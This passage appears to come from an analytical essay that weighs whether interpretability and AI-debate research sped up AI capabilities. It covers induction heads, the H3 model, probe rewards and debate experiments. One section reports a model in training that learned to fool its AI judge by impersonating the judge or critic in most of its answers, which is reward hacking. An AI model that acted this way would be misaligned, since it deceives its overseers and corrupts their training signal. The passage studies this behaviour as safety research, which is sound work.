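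They concluded that whether to publish depends on the finding. Publishing more evidence for a known result carries very little risk, while publishing a foundational insight into how networks work carries the most, so its discoverers should first show it only to a few trusted people. They also warned that five harmless papers are weak evidence that a major sixth one will be harmless, because a few publications probably account for most of the impact.

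Hobbhahn and Chan also suspected that a tool's value for capabilities is proportional to its value for alignment. If so, interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it did not yet work very well. Warnings about interpretability that looked wrong in 2023 could then prove correct once the field succeeds.

The researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, wanted a large, open field and thought that worrying about indirect effects was "too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile". He thought the choice of research mattered more than the choice to publish. Stephen Casper similarly thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Nate Soares would have preferred a large community that shared its research internally but not outside it. A commenter praised Anthropic's work on the circuits inside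 transformers (the standard design for language models) but still expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful".

### Induction heads and the H3 model

That work included the discovery of induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" appears again, the induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. Anthropic's researchers argued that this copying accounts for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

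Transformers use attention, which compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. State space models keep a running summary instead, so their computation grows more slowly, but they used to be worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tasks related to induction heads. In one, a model has to recall the symbol that followed a special marker. In the other, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a" again, and should output 2.

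Existing state space models did badly at these tasks, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, that could do both. They then measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

| Model | Recall after a marker | Recall from pairs | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
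| GSS, a state space model | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with the transformer, which suggests that the tasks had exposed a real weakness. But the version that beat the transformer also had two attention layers, and GSS with those layers did almost as well as H3 despite failing the marker task. The design inspired by interpretability therefore accounts for little of the best result. Fu and colleagues scaled up the version with attention to 2.7 billion parameters, and it predicted text slightly better than a transformer of that size. A 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a comparable transformer. This speedup came from using a state space model and did not depend on induction heads.

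It is also unclear how much H3 depended on Anthropic's discovery. Fu and colleagues took the task with pairs from a 2016 paper, published years before the work on induction heads. Anthropic contributed a reason to think that such a simple task matters for language.

*Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post, presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. One commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for capability advances, but none of those advances had lasted as models grew. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, was more positive and listed H3 and a later model, BASED, among many improvements that came from interpretability. Potts counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, which makes the list longer but less relevant to the research that worried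 Hobbhahn and Chan.

Potts was less impressed by the benefits for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it without analysing the model's internal mechanisms. So in 2025 the safety benefit of interpretability was also largely a hope.

### Interpretability in model training

Nanda guessed in 2023 that using interpretability to assist RLHF could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. In 2026, researchers published several methods of this kind.

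In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect claims the model had probably made up and to score its attempts to withdraw or correct them. They used the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The resulting system made 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and did about as well on standard benchmarks.

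Most of this improvement depended on keeping the probes running while the model was in use. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from the effect of inserting those corrections into the text as the model wrote. Still, scoring a correction with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as having a stronger model check it. Like the AI feedback in Constitutional AI, the probes are a cheap source of rewards that developers could use for other goals.

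In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined the data that developers use to teach models people's preferences. Their method finds the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so developers can choose which ones a model should learn. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak. The method can also strengthen safeguards or make a model more playful, and customers would pay for some of those changes.

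The largest claim comes from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that the company trained to be interpretable from the start. It is competitive with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. If interpretability caused that saving, it would be a serious externality. But other developers' models also differ in data and design, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from interpretability.

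Interpretability can therefore improve training, at least in fairly small open models, but outsiders can't tell whether it has sped up the most advanced AI.

### What the tests would have said about induction heads

A suitable cut-off date is 27 December 2022, the day before the H3 paper is dated. MIRI's default would have flagged the research on induction heads. MIRI's argument fits this case well, since a better understanding of networks led to a use that the discoverers of induction heads had not intended. Anthropic's rule would have cleared the research as alignment science.

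It would also have passed the balance test under the stricter standard, because describing a mechanism does not change any model's scores. Any interpretability research that only observes a model would pass for the same reason, no matter how much it helps people design the next one. Such research would fail the looser standard, which requires a measured gain in safety.

Whether MIRI's flag was a false alarm depends on how large an externality has to be to count. Somebody did use the research to build a better language model, so the flag was right if any such use counts. It looks like a false alarm so far if the research has to have noticeably changed the pace of AI progress.

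### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two copies of a system answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which copy gave the most useful true information. The copies learn by playing against each other, and one wins only if the other loses.

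Suppose a person asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of passports but can follow the argument. The proposal relies on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

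Irving and colleagues supported this with an argument from complexity theory. Suppose one system says there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the judge can add and check whether a single number is prime. If the other system disagrees, the first has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the second picks the half it disputes. After about 20 steps they disagree about one number, which the judge can check. If both systems play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which experts believe is much larger than the class of problems whose solutions the judge could check alone.

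The only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six. The players saw the whole picture and chose pixels by search, so the experiment showed that honesty had an advantage in this game, but it did not show that debate could train a more capable model.

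By the end of 2018, a careful reader could already have suspected that debate research might also advance capabilities. Irving and colleagues hoped to align AI "without sacrificing model strength", and suggested that systems could simulate debates after training "to strengthen answers". That would get a tick on the X-Risk Sheet, which counts better reasoning as a general goal. It was much less certain that debate would work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) called the first results promising but asked whether lying would still be harder than telling the truth when statements are difficult to check.

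Debate turned out to need a model about a hundred times larger than even Christiano had expected. None of the tests requires an estimate of when a method will start to work, although the method can't do good or harm until it does.

### Debate in 2025 and 2026

In early experiments with language, debate often helped when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but it helped less when the judge could see everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the second situation with programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

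Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with letting the proposer argue unopposed, and made no clear difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them, though this explanation is tentative with only five pairs. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so most of the benefit came from a single independent criticism.

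In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further and trained a Gemini model through debate, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The task was competition mathematics, but the judge had no answer key.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between that method and training without a critic.

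The critic could write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak.

In mathematics the capability gain is small, and a developer with an answer key would do better to use it. The gain could be larger for open-ended work, where developers already train models with AI judges and have no answer key for detecting when a model starts to cheat. A method that prevents this cheating would be valuable for both safety and business. Kenton and colleagues do not yet know whether their results extend to those tasks.

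A more cooperative kind of debate has produced larger gains. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model discuss a problem, then trained the model to prefer the reasoning behind the majority's answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model working alone rose from 29.7 to 51.2 per cent. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) also reports that training a model to take part in debates makes it more accurate when it works alone.

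Samanta and colleagues cite the 2018 proposal, but their method has no judge and rewards agreement instead of successful criticism. The method is weak evidence that the proposal advanced capabilities, because researchers could have had models compare answers without it. As with interpretability, the outcome is not settled. The flag on the X-Risk Sheet would have looked like a false alarm for years, but it might still prove correct if debate makes AI judges reliable enough for general training.

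### Verdicts on induction heads and debate

The balance test uses the stricter standard.

| Test | Induction heads, 27 December 2022 | Debate, 31 December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding by default | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for understanding how models learn from a prompt | Flagged, unless somebody accepts the case for supervising systems more capable than the judge |
| Aim of the research | Cleared: interpretability counts as alignment science | Cleared: the stated purpose was alignment |
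| Balance | Cleared: describing a mechanism does not change a model's scores | No verdict: nobody had trained a language model this way |
| X-Risk Sheet | No verdict: the answer depends on whether other people's use of the finding counts | Flagged: the proposal suggested using debate to strengthen answers |
| Capabilities correlation | No verdict: no interpretability scores across many models | No verdict: no debate scores across many models |
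| Replaceability | No verdict: one of H3's two tasks was already known, but the net value was unclear | No verdict: nobody knew when the method would work or who would want it first |
| Outcome by late 2026 | Not settled: it inspired some new designs, with no clear effect on the strongest models | Not settled: small gains in mathematics, and unknown effects on open-ended work |
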